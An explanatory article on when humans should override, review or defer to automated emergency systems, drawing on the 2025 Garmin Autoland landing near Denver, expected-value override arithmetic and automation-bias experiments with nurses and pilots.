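# Human review and override of automated emergency decisions in safety-critical systems

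## Automated emergency decisions and the points at which people can review them

Reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and cars contain systems that act automatically when harm is seconds or minutes away. For example, a reactor inserts its control rods to stop the chain reaction, and a car brakes before its driver can react. An automated emergency decision is a choice that a machine makes and carries out, or orders a person to carry out, to prevent imminent harm. People can override the decision, review it afterwards or defer to it. An override is a human action that stops, reverses or replaces the automated action while that can still make a difference. After-the-fact review is an examination of the decision after the emergency by the operator's employer, a safety investigator, a regulator or a court. Deference means letting the decision stand without substituting one's own judgement.

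### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet the cabin lost pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft had two linked functions from the avionics company Garmin: Emergency Descent Mode, which brings an aircraft down to thicker air, and Autoland, which picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Both engaged automatically, and the King Air landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport at about 2:20 p.m.

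AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) includes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. Its chief executive, Chris Townsley, said neither pilot was incapacitated. He said they left Autoland on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and could only use the system in a "binary (all-or-nothing)" way. They were ready to take over if it malfunctioned, he said. Townsley cited FAR 91.3, the US rule that gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and permits departures from other rules in an emergency.

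Meanwhile, a synthetic voice on the radio was announcing "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, and the tower controller closed the airport to other traffic. The crew had trouble correcting the message. AvBrief's *So Who’s Really in Charge Here?* reports that a pilot flying nearby recorded part of the exchange. Autoland had locked the King Air's radios on the emergency frequency, and someone else on that frequency had to explain to the crew that only cancelling Autoland would unlock them.

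Almost everything known about the crew's reasoning comes from their employer, which had an interest in presenting it favorably. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it was investigating, and that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said it was collecting information to see whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published findings since. The pilots had still not spoken in public when The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, examined the event in January 2026.

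The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes how the system responds when the cabin loses pressure. Emergency Descent Mode turns the aircraft, by default 90 degrees to the left, and takes it down to 15,000 feet. If nobody has switched the mode off by then, Autoland starts after a two-minute delay in which a pilot can cancel it. Because the system acts on low cabin pressure and the absence of a cancelling input, it cannot distinguish an unconscious crew from one that has decided to wait.

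### Acting, blocking and handing back

Autoland activated near Denver because the people on board had not acted. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), describes a similar function in the Airbus A350 airliner. After a loss of pressure, the crew gets an alert, and if they do not react within 15 seconds, the autopilot begins a rapid descent. The delay is longer when the danger develops more slowly. King Air magazine (2023) described a timer that displays a message when nobody has touched a Garmin control for 20 minutes. After another minute the message turns amber and a chime sounds; 30 seconds later it turns red and the Autoland sequence begins. In each case the designers treat a lack of response as evidence of incapacity, so overriding the system amounts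 to showing that someone can respond.

A machine that blocks a human's action needs a different kind of evidence, because the human is present and may have a reason for the action. According to the pilots' association AOPA, Garmin's stability protection nudges the controls back only when the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. The main evidence for this step is the flight path. If the pilot resists for some time, as a person disoriented in cloud might, the system switches the autopilot to a mode that levels the wings. If the pilot leaves that mode on for long enough, Autoland takes full control from the pilot.

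Automation can also respond to a problem by returning control to the pilot. According to ManualsLib's *Pilot's Guide*, a Garmin autopilot disengages after a system failure or when its sensor data are invalid, and a flashing red light signals the change. This prevents the autopilot from steering by false readings, but it also gives the pilot control when the readings are least reliable, perhaps after an hour of only monitoring the flight. The Air Current lists an autopilot that disconnects with little warning among the common traps of automated flight. The pilot can fly manually after the disconnection but cannot override it to keep a failed autopilot running.

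### Errors and resistance

A missed action is a machine's failure to act when there is real danger. A spurious action is one it takes when there is no danger, or one that does not fit the danger. For example, lift doors that close on a passenger's arm have missed an action, while doors that keep reopening when nobody is in the way are acting spuriously. A more sensitive sensor will usually prevent more injuries but cause more unnecessary reopenings. The same trade-off exists in far more dangerous equipment.

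Autoland appears to have activated spuriously at least once. On 14 September 2024, an unidentified object struck a Cirrus Vision Jet on approach to Austin, Texas. According to IFATCA, the pilot reported that the impact set off Autoland, and preliminary data from the aircraft's maintenance computer showed two ten-second activations. The pilot then landed the jet.

The King Air case is harder to classify. The aircraft did lose pressure, and descending was an appropriate response. The automatic landing was meant for a crew unable to fly, but according to the operator, the pilots still could. Strictly speaking, the landing was therefore spurious, even if the two pilots, who were busy and in icing cloud, found it useful.

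Service experience cannot yet show how often Autoland would fail when needed. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reported that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models carried it by October 2026. A day later Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted one recorded real-world activation, near Denver, but that count leaves out Austin. On that record, Autoland has never landed an aircraft whose pilot really was incapacitated. Flight instructor Joe Casey's personal estimate is that aircraft with the system had flown roughly 250,000 hours by the end of 2025 (Casey and Casey, in *He Says, She Says*). Even if it is right, the estimate mostly shows that Autoland is rarely needed.

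Protections also differ in whether a person can override them. With hard protection, the human cannot override the automated limit or action while it is active. A washing machine, for example, keeps its door locked while the drum spins. Soft protection resists, but a person can override it with deliberate effort, as when a driver turns the wheel firmly against a car's lane-keeping function. Simple formulas relate the choice between hard and soft protection to the error rates of the machine and the human.

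A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the red disconnect button on the control yoke once. This lets a recovered pilot take back control, but a conscious, hostile pilot can do so just as easily. The King Air's crew, however, could get their radios back only by cancelling the automatic landing, which a pilot who wants to correct one wrong message may well be unwilling to do. Townsley named this all-or-nothing design among the reasons for leaving the system on.

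### Review before, during and afterwards

People can examine an automated emergency decision before anyone needs it, while the machine is carrying it out, or once it is over.

Before use, engineers and regulators can change nearly everything about the system, including what triggers it, how long it waits, whether it has a cancel button and what the manual tells the pilot. They have years to do this. Garmin began test flights for Autoland in 2014, achieved its first fully automated landing in early 2016 and obtained certification in 2020. Reviewers at this stage cannot see the actual emergency, so they must assume one. The Air Current reports that the safety case for Autoland assumed an incapacitated crew. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, explained that a flight without a working pilot is unlikely to end well. Garmin therefore argued that regulators should require less reliability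 from Autoland than from the double- or triple-redundant equipment that lands airliners in fog. The benchmark for airliners is no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. The American and European regulators broadly agreed with Garmin, though neither the company nor the FAA would say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

That reasoning is sound when the alternative is a near-certain crash. The approval did not rest on a comparison between Autoland and two healthy pilots flying the aircraft. The flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

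The supplement also gives little of the information a supervising pilot would want. It does not mention that Autoland cannot go around, that is, abandon a landing and climb away. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority did warn of this, and also that Autoland cannot detect other aircraft and that some software versions may choose an airport with a closed runway. Published guidance conflicts on whether Autoland responds to a resolution advisory, which is an order from an aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) to climb, descend or change vertical speed. The Civil Aviation Authority says Autoland will not respond, while IFATCA says it can comply. Workshop inspection is limited because a real activation creates an in-flight emergency. AvBrief's *Colorado Autoland* points out that installers run many checks but cannot fully test the function before they return the aircraft.

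An override during the emergency can change the outcome of only that event. It requires time, a working control and enough information to know that the machine is wrong. The King Air's crew had at least 19 minutes, far more than the 15 seconds an A350 crew gets before the descent begins, but they lacked information they might have needed. Their manual had not explained that Autoland would land even if a vehicle was on the runway, and that only the pilots could then prevent a collision.

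Controllers on the ground have to decide in the same minutes, but they cannot command the aircraft and can only clear other traffic out of its way. The British regulator advises them to assume a medical emergency on board, which would have been wrong, though cautious, near Denver. IFATCA complains that no international standard governs how such systems behave, and that European research projects have not settled who is responsible for keeping other aircraft clear while one of these systems is flying.

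Reviews after a flight can change how later flights are conducted and settle who is responsible for what happened. Official safety investigations aim to prevent recurrence and do not assign blame or liability. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the agency determines the probable cause of each civil aviation accident in the United States, issues recommendations, and hears appeals when the FAA acts against a pilot's certificate. One change listed in the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* is clearer maintenance guidance for fitting the actuator that trims the tail of the DHC-3, a small utility aircraft. Courts, by contrast, can award compensation or convict, and the prospect of either may alter what manufacturers build and what operators are willing to do.

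Later reviewers usually have the most evidence, but they also know the outcome, which can make an event seem more foreseeable than it was. This is called hindsight bias. Deanna Casey raises the problem in defending the crew, pointing out that readers in armchairs have quiet and time that the pilots did not. She thinks the pilots decided rightly, though she would probably have chosen otherwise, and she expects future training to encourage pilots to switch Autoland off. The Air Current judged that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for using the system, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. A good outcome distorts review in the opposite way, because it attracts less scrutiny. Joe Casey doubted that there would be an official investigation, but Straub said that Garmin was learning from the event, which had exposed a gap in the assumptions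 behind the approval.

### Who should have the last word

Those who want humans to keep final authority argue that prior approval is limited because designers cannot foresee every emergency. The first emergency in which Autoland landed an aircraft was already outside its designers' assumptions. A person on the spot can also use facts that no sensor supplies. The certification specialist Anna Dietrich told The Air Current that accountability can rest only with a human being or an organisation of human beings. Aviation law places it with the pilot in command, and it is hard to justify holding pilots to account for an action they had no power to stop. Joe Casey fears a culture that praises pressing buttons, because in the many depressurisation exercises he has run, the pilots who took hold of the controls first did best and those who began by pressing buttons did worse. His evidence is one instructor's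 observation, without a controlled comparison. Final authority does not oblige anyone to intervene, and by Townsley's account the crew exercised theirs by leaving Autoland on.

The rival position gives authority to the human or the machine, whichever is more likely to be right in the time available. It starts from the accident that inspired Autoland. In October 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew on for hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. The two pilots had final authority but could not use it. Lack of oxygen also impairs judgement before it causes unconsciousness, so a pilot who feels fit may be a poor judge of their own condition. Sharing control between pilots and automation can cause errors too. In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus crashed in France, killing 87 people, probably because the crew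 entered a command in the wrong autopilot mode. Dietrich argues that automating a whole function is generally safer because it reduces or removes such mix-ups, and digital engine controls already regulate fuel flow more consistently than a pilot could. Casey's report that most of the people who pressed buttons pressed the wrong ones also supports this position. On this view, final authority depends on the error rates of the machine and of the human under the same time pressure, not on rank, and it may pass from one to the other as time runs out. Autoland has made one landing in service, and none of its cases involved an incapacitated pilot, so its error rate must still be estimated from tests and analysis.

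## Calculating whether an override makes a system safer

Some mistakes are much more common than others, and some do much more harm, so a comparison of a human with a machine has to account for both. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a test that does this, designed for deciding whether a human or a machine should detect failures. With a small change, the same arithmetic shows whether letting a human override a machine makes the system safer.

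### The expected-value test

The test requires two error rates for both the human and the machine: the share of real failures missed and the share of normal occasions that produce a false alarm. In an emergency system, a miss leads to a missed action and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary one. The test also requires the prior probability of a failure, which is its probability before anyone looks at the evidence, along with the losses from wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones. These inputs are the same whether the human or the machine decides.

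Let p be the prior probability, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let M and F be the costs of a miss and a false alarm, each measured against a correct decision. The average loss per occasion is then:

p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

The job should go to whichever of the human or the machine has the lower expected harm. Suppose a human misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal occasions, while a machine misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal occasions. If a failure is present on one occasion in 1,000, the machine is the better choice only when a miss does more than about 47 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a failure is present on one occasion in 100, that threshold falls to about 4.7 times, because the machine's lower miss rate matters more when failures are more common.

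The reasoning resembles signal detection theory, which describes how an observer tells a signal from background noise. The theory separates the observer's sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, from the threshold at which the observer responds. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold can be calculated from the prior probability of a signal, the observer's sensitivity, and the relative harm of false alarms and misses. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas greater sensitivity can reduce both. Researchers still apply the theory to human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, and lists the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the factors that shape how a supervisor interprets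 the evidence.

A catch rate therefore means little by itself. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that if false alarms carried no penalty, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. Similarly, an operator who cancelled every automatic shutdown would prevent the necessary ones as well as the spurious ones.

### Warning, braking and blocking

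A designer also has to decide how forcefully the machine should act. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, examined two driving situations. In one, the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver does not brake. The computer could warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. In the other, the driver is about to change lanes while a faster vehicle approaches from behind in the next lane. The computer could warn the driver, resist the steering, or block it.

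Symbols in quotation marks stand for the computer's judgement, and symbols without them stand for the truth. U means the traffic situation is unsafe, and S means it is safe. A means the driver is taking the action in question, and NA means the driver is not. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe.

For braking, the computer watches the traffic first and checks the driver only if it finds danger. A warning prevents the accident with this probability, where IA means that the driver initiates the action:

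P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver responding to a warning in time, so it always prevents at least as many of these accidents as a warning does. If the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, automatic braking prevents 94% of the accidents. If only 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time, the warning prevents 66%.

Automatic braking can do more harm than a warning when the road is clear. The computer then intervenes wrongly with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), whether it warns or brakes. A false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, but false braking may get the car hit from behind. The computer may also fail to detect that the driver is already braking, in which case the driver would feel somewhat stronger braking than expected. Inagaki and Sheridan expect such failures to be rare, because a modern car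 can easily detect when its brakes are applied.

For a lane change the computer works in the opposite order. It infers the driver's intention, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the traffic allows the move. Here hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, and soft protection makes the wheel slightly stiffer. With BO meaning that the driver breaks off the lane change, the probabilities of preventing an accident are:

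- Hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)
- Soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
- Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

Suppose the computer detects 90% of intended lane changes and 95% of dangers. Hard protection then prevents 86% of the accidents. If 80% of drivers give way to the stiff wheel, soft protection prevents 68%, and if 60% obey a warning, the warning prevents 51%. Better or worse sensors would change these figures, but hard protection would always prevent the most accidents because all three formulas include the same two detection rates.

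That ranking counts only the accidents the protection is meant to prevent, not those it causes. When the lane change is safe, the computer wrongly opposes it with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), again the same for all three designs. A driver can ignore a mistaken warning or push through a mistaken soft protection, but hard protection prevents the manoeuvre. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the result as a missed chance to change lanes, which is mild, but it would be much worse if the driver were steering around an object in the road.

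Designers cannot easily make P("U"|S), the probability of a false alarm, small. Inagaki and Sheridan note that engineers tend to accept more false alarms to have fewer misses, and that no single threshold suits all drivers, because they differ in skill and in their sense of risk. The computer could wait and collect more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Waiting is less of a problem when the computer acts automatically, because the driver doesn't have to respond.

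Hard protection does the least harm where nobody would have a good reason to take the blocked action. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots responded at once to a terrain warning but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki can hardly imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together, and argues that a machine might reasonably retract the brakes by itself.

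Adding the severity of each outcome to Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas, which omit it, shows when the accidents prevented by hard protection justify the safe manoeuvres it blocks. Suppose 1% of attempted lane changes are unsafe and the computer mistakes 2% of the safe ones for unsafe. Under soft protection, suppose 20% of drivers override the computer when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. With the sensors from the previous example, hard protection is better if an accident is more than about eight times as bad as a blocked safe manoeuvre. A motorway collision is far worse than eight missed exits, so the driver should not be able to override the computer. If the blocked manoeuvre would have avoided a collision, the two outcomes are roughly equally bad and soft protection is better.

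Drivers consider more than accident rates when they judge these designs. Inagaki and Sheridan report simulator experiments in which warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action because some drivers disregarded them. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, although it too prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but may resist one that forbids what they want to do. The simulated computer made no errors, so bad experiences during the test cannot explain the resistance. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, adds that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it stops fewer mistakes. These preferences affect safety if drivers switch off a system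 they dislike.

### What an operator's objection is worth

Whether an override makes an emergency system safer depends on how often the system's action is wrong, how often the operator overrides wrong actions, and how often the operator overrides right ones. The same calculation applies whether the operator presses a cancel button or pushes through a stiff steering wheel.

Suppose one in 1,000 automated actions is wrong, and the operator objects to 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. These rates are invented, though experiments can measure real ones. In a million actions, 1,000 are wrong, and the operator objects to 800 of them. The operator also objects to 49,950 of the 999,000 right actions, so only 1.6% of the objections concern a wrong action. If every objection cancels the action, the override makes the system safer only when leaving a wrong action in place does over 62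 times as much harm as cancelling a right one.

In general, if q is the share of actions that are wrong, h the operator's objection rate for wrong actions and f the rate for right ones, the break-even cost ratio is:

(1 − q) × f ÷ (q × h)

In many emergency systems, cancelling a right action does more harm than leaving a wrong one in place. A spurious reactor shutdown loses electricity production, while cancelling a necessary one could lead to an accident. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, and cancelling a right action does 100 times as much harm as allowing a wrong one. An operator who catches 80% of wrong actions then reduces total harm only by objecting to fewer than about one right action in 125,000. The case for an override is much stronger where the wrong action is itself deadly.

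For a reliable machine, training an operator to leave right actions alone can help more than training the operator to spot wrong ones. If the operator objects to 0.1% of right actions instead of 5%, and still catches 80% of wrong ones, about 44.5% of objections are correct and the break-even ratio falls from 62 to 1.25. If the operator instead catches all wrong actions but still objects to 5% of right ones, the ratio falls only to 50.

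The machine's own reliability matters just as much. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the original operator, with no more skill than before, is correct in 64% of objections. The override then makes the system safer even if leaving a wrong action in place does only a little over half as much harm as cancelling a right one. An operator who improves safety by overriding an unreliable machine can reduce it by overriding a more reliable one, so engineers need to repeat the calculation when they upgrade the equipment.

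The calculation above applies to overrides that stop an action the machine has taken. A button that starts an action the machine has missed needs a separate calculation, because its main risk is an unnecessary activation. Where unnecessary activations do little harm, as with many shutdowns, it may make sense to let an operator start the action but not cancel it.

### The deadline

Because a late override cannot prevent the harm, engineers have to multiply its benefit by the probability that the operator finishes before the deadline. The harm from cancelling right actions may not shrink in the same way. For example, a driver who releases the brakes too late to gain anything from it can still make a collision worse. If that harm stays the same, the break-even ratio rises as the chance of finishing in time falls:

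| Machine wrong | Right actions objected to | Break-even ratio if the operator always finishes in time | If half the time | If one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 62 | 125 | 624 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.56 | 1.1 | 5.6 |

If late objections have no effect, shortening the deadline reduces the override's benefit and harm by the same proportion. The break-even ratio therefore stays the same, but the override has less effect on safety as the deadline gets shorter.

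Estimating the chance of success means comparing people's response times with the time available. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes an experiment in which automated steering failed without any alert. The researchers classified each failure by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, and measured drivers' steering responses over a wide range of these times. The chance may be close to zero for emergency braking. To override mistaken braking, a driver would have to notice the fault, evaluate it, decide to intervene and act within a few seconds, which Inagaki considered unrealistic.

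A shortage of time can also shift authority from one party to the other during a single event. Inagaki analysed an engine failure alert during take-off. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1 and to continue once the aircraft has reached it. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. Pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

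Inagaki compared the expected losses after an engine-failure alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation. The proof uses a probabilistic model, so the exact speed at which authority should pass to the computer depends on the error rates and losses assumed in the model.

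Pilots sometimes misinterpret an "engine failure" message, which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki proved that if pilots are to keep authority throughout, the display must support the decision directly, for instance by showing "Go" or "Abort". But in later experiments, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority to the automation did.

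Another compromise gives the operator a short time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. Inagaki reports that the veto period gave the shortest expected completion time, but the operator's workload was lowest when the computer acted without waiting and told the operator afterwards.

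*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of false and late alarms together, using software monitors on simulated robots in place of human operators. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot stops, resets and tries the task again. The researchers saved the state of each simulation at many points and reran it from there under different responses, 128,340 times in all. This showed what would have happened without an intervention, which accident investigators can rarely determine.

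Even an ideal detector that identified every failure immediately would lose more from needless resets than it gained from early stops if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, did worse than never intervening. Of 66 failed attempts by one of the robot control models, only 14 included a saved point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery manoeuvre raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response would have had an even chance from any saved point, however accurate the alarm.

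These percentages do not apply to reactors or aircraft. Every failed attempt in the study ended by running out of time, so stopping early saved only time. If the failures had injured people, many more false alarms would have been acceptable.

### When the inputs are wrong

The operator's 80% catch rate in the override example applies only if the cause of the machine's error doesn't also affect what the operator sees. If the operator and the machine rely on the same faulty sensor, the operator's display looks just as it would if the action were right, and the operator objects only 5% of the time. Suppose half of the machine's wrong actions have this cause. The operator's overall catch rate drops to 42.5%, and the break-even ratio rises from 62 to about 118. If all the wrong actions come from the shared sensor, an objection is no evidence that the action is wrong, and the ratio reaches 999.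 A separate instrument or a window may therefore help the operator more than a second display of the same reading.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result for people advised by AI. If the human's information largely overlaps with the AI's but the human treats the two as independent evidence, relying on the AI alone is best once the AI is more capable than the human. In the same model, a person who correctly accounts for the overlap always adds some value.

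Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the computer's errors about the driver are independent of its errors about the traffic, so they treat double errors as negligible. If each error has a 5% probability and the two are independent, both occur only 0.25% of the time. If a single fault causes both, they could occur together up to 5% of the time, or 20 times as often. Multiplying the error rates of two functions that share a camera or a power supply can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

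An average error rate hides how often a machine is wrong in situations its designers did not foresee. Suppose one action in 1,000 takes place in such a situation, and the machine is wrong in half of those cases but in only one in 1,000 of the others. The unforeseen situations then account for a third of all its wrong actions. An operator who catches 80% of wrong actions and objects to 5% of correct ones would be right in 94% of objections in those situations and in only 1.6% elsewhere. This is the best mathematical argument for keeping an override on a very reliable machine, but it works only if the operator can recognise the unforeseen situations and object only in them. The 80% catch rate also may not hold in a situation for which nobody has trained.

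The error rates of people and machines also depend on the design of the system they work in. In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, Sheridan and Nadler (2006) examined 37 failures in aviation, other transport, process plants and elsewhere. They concluded that almost none came from random human or machine failure, and blamed poor design of the combined system. In one case, the automatic throttle of an Airbus A300 stopped controlling the speed during a descent off Florida. A green indicator turned amber and a lit button went dark, but the crew apparently believed the system was still working. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the selected speed and stalled. In some other aircraft, the crew has to silence a warning when the throttle disconnects. Pilots with such a warning would presumably miss fewer disconnections, so a miss rate measured in one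 cockpit may not apply in another.

The rates can also affect each other. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes how people respond less to an alert as its false alarms increase, and rely less on its silence as its misses increase. Making a warning more sensitive raises P("U"|U) but may lower the chance that the driver obeys it. Hard protection avoids this loss, but only while people leave it switched on.

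Often nobody knows the rates. To show with 95% confidence that a machine is wrong no more than once in 1,000 times, testers need about 3,000 consecutive actions without an error. Autoland's single landing near Denver falls far short of that. The robot researchers had 262 failures among 1,562 original attempts, but no reactor operator could collect that many. Inagaki reports that Sheridan himself called the data for comparing humans and machines in a particular context "mostly unavailable". *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) has the same limitation because its method for balancing automation against oversight requires measured harm probabilities and costs for each deployment.

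A range of estimates can be enough to decide whether an override is worthwhile. If the operator objects to between 0.1% and 5% of right actions, and the other rates match the first example, the break-even cost ratio lies between 1.25 and 62. For any objection rate in that range, an override is worthwhile if the real cost ratio is 200 and harmful if it is 0.01. If the real ratio is between 1.25 and 62, engineers need better measurements to tell whether an override would help.

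The same approach helps when people disagree about how bad each error is. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) considers whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence or leave it. If wrongly removing a kidney from the sequence is β times as bad as wrongly keeping it there, the kidney should stay when the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + β). The study sets seven values of β in advance, from 0.1 to 9, so that readers who weigh the two errors differently can compare the results. For an override, β becomes the harm from leaving a wrong action in place divided by the harm from cancelling a right one.

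Suppose a plant's owner, who pays for every unnecessary shutdown, puts that ratio at 5, and a regulator concerned with the people living nearby puts it at 0.01. If the break-even ratio is 62, both should reject the override despite their disagreement. If the break-even ratio is 1.25, the owner should want the override and the regulator should oppose it. More accurate error rates would resolve this dispute only if they moved the break-even ratio above 5 or below 0.01.

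## How well people catch a wrong automated decision

The examples above assumed that an operator objects to 80% of wrong actions. Experiments with students and pilots have found much lower rates, even when evidence that the machine was wrong was clearly visible. A recent experiment with nurses found that a bad prediction can lead people to misjudge cases they would judge correctly on their own.

### A misleading prediction on the ward

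Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published the nursing experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a sample of 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant judged ten patient cases and rated their concern about each out of ten. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Everyone saw a chart of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

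The university reports that participants did 50 to 60% better with accurate predictions and over 100% worse when the algorithm was most wrong. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, gives wider ranges, from 53 to 67% better with the best predictions and from 96 to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The percentages compare how well participants separated emergencies from other cases with and without AI. If participants working alone rated their concern for emergency patients three points higher on average than for other patients, a 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points. A 120% deterioration would change it to minus 0.6, meaning they were slightly less concerned about the emergency patients than about the others.

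The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants handled easily without it, but participants did not correct its errors when they saw its predictions. Annotations that pointed away from the wrong prediction had very little influence, and Rayo said the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, overrode everything else. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell a right prediction from a wrong one, and the researchers do not blame laziness.

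An average would hide how far scores fall when the AI is badly wrong. The midpoints of the two ranges are a 60% gain when the AI is excellent and a 108% loss when it is badly wrong. At those values, an AI that was excellent in two cases out of three and badly wrong in the third would still raise the average score slightly.

The experiment is a limited guide to how well people override automated decisions. Most participants were still in training, and they only rated their concern about a patient and did not have to stop anything. An operator facing an automated emergency decision has a harder task because they must also act before a deadline. But an error is easier to notice when a car brakes hard on an empty road than when a screen shows a wrong percentage.

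### Cockpit experiments of the 1990s

The Ohio State result is the latest in a long series. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simplified flying tasks on a computer. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, and half had only the instruments. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could fail. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

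Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, however, they gave 83 right responses against the other group's 72, and they did better overall. The aid was worth having, but the students were poor at catching its mistakes. If people catch 35% of wrong decisions instead of 80%, the break-even ratio in the earlier expected-value example rises from 62 to about 144.

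Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, and telling students in training that they must verify made no difference. Teaching students about automation bias cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they overlooked just as many unannounced events.

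Pilots did no better than students pressing buttons for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to justify doing so.

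*What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist, so automation accounts for perhaps 50 of the 75 percentage points. Experience does not reliably prevent such errors. In one study the paper cites, wrong advice made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms. In another, experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss events the automation had not announced.

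Researchers disagree about why people miss wrong automated decisions. Some think people save effort by relying on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence, and others think people trust the machine too much. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They followed it despite underestimating its accuracy, which is hard to explain by excessive trust.

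Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person has seen it and still follows the machine. A designer may be able to help someone who hasn't looked by making a gauge larger or placing it better, but this will do little for someone who has seen the reading and discounted it. A person can also fall between the two by looking at the gauge without taking in what it shows.

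For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that deliberately interrupt easy agreement and make the user reflect. That may suit a radiologist working through a list of scans, but in an emergency that lasts seconds, reflecting uses up the time in which an override could work.

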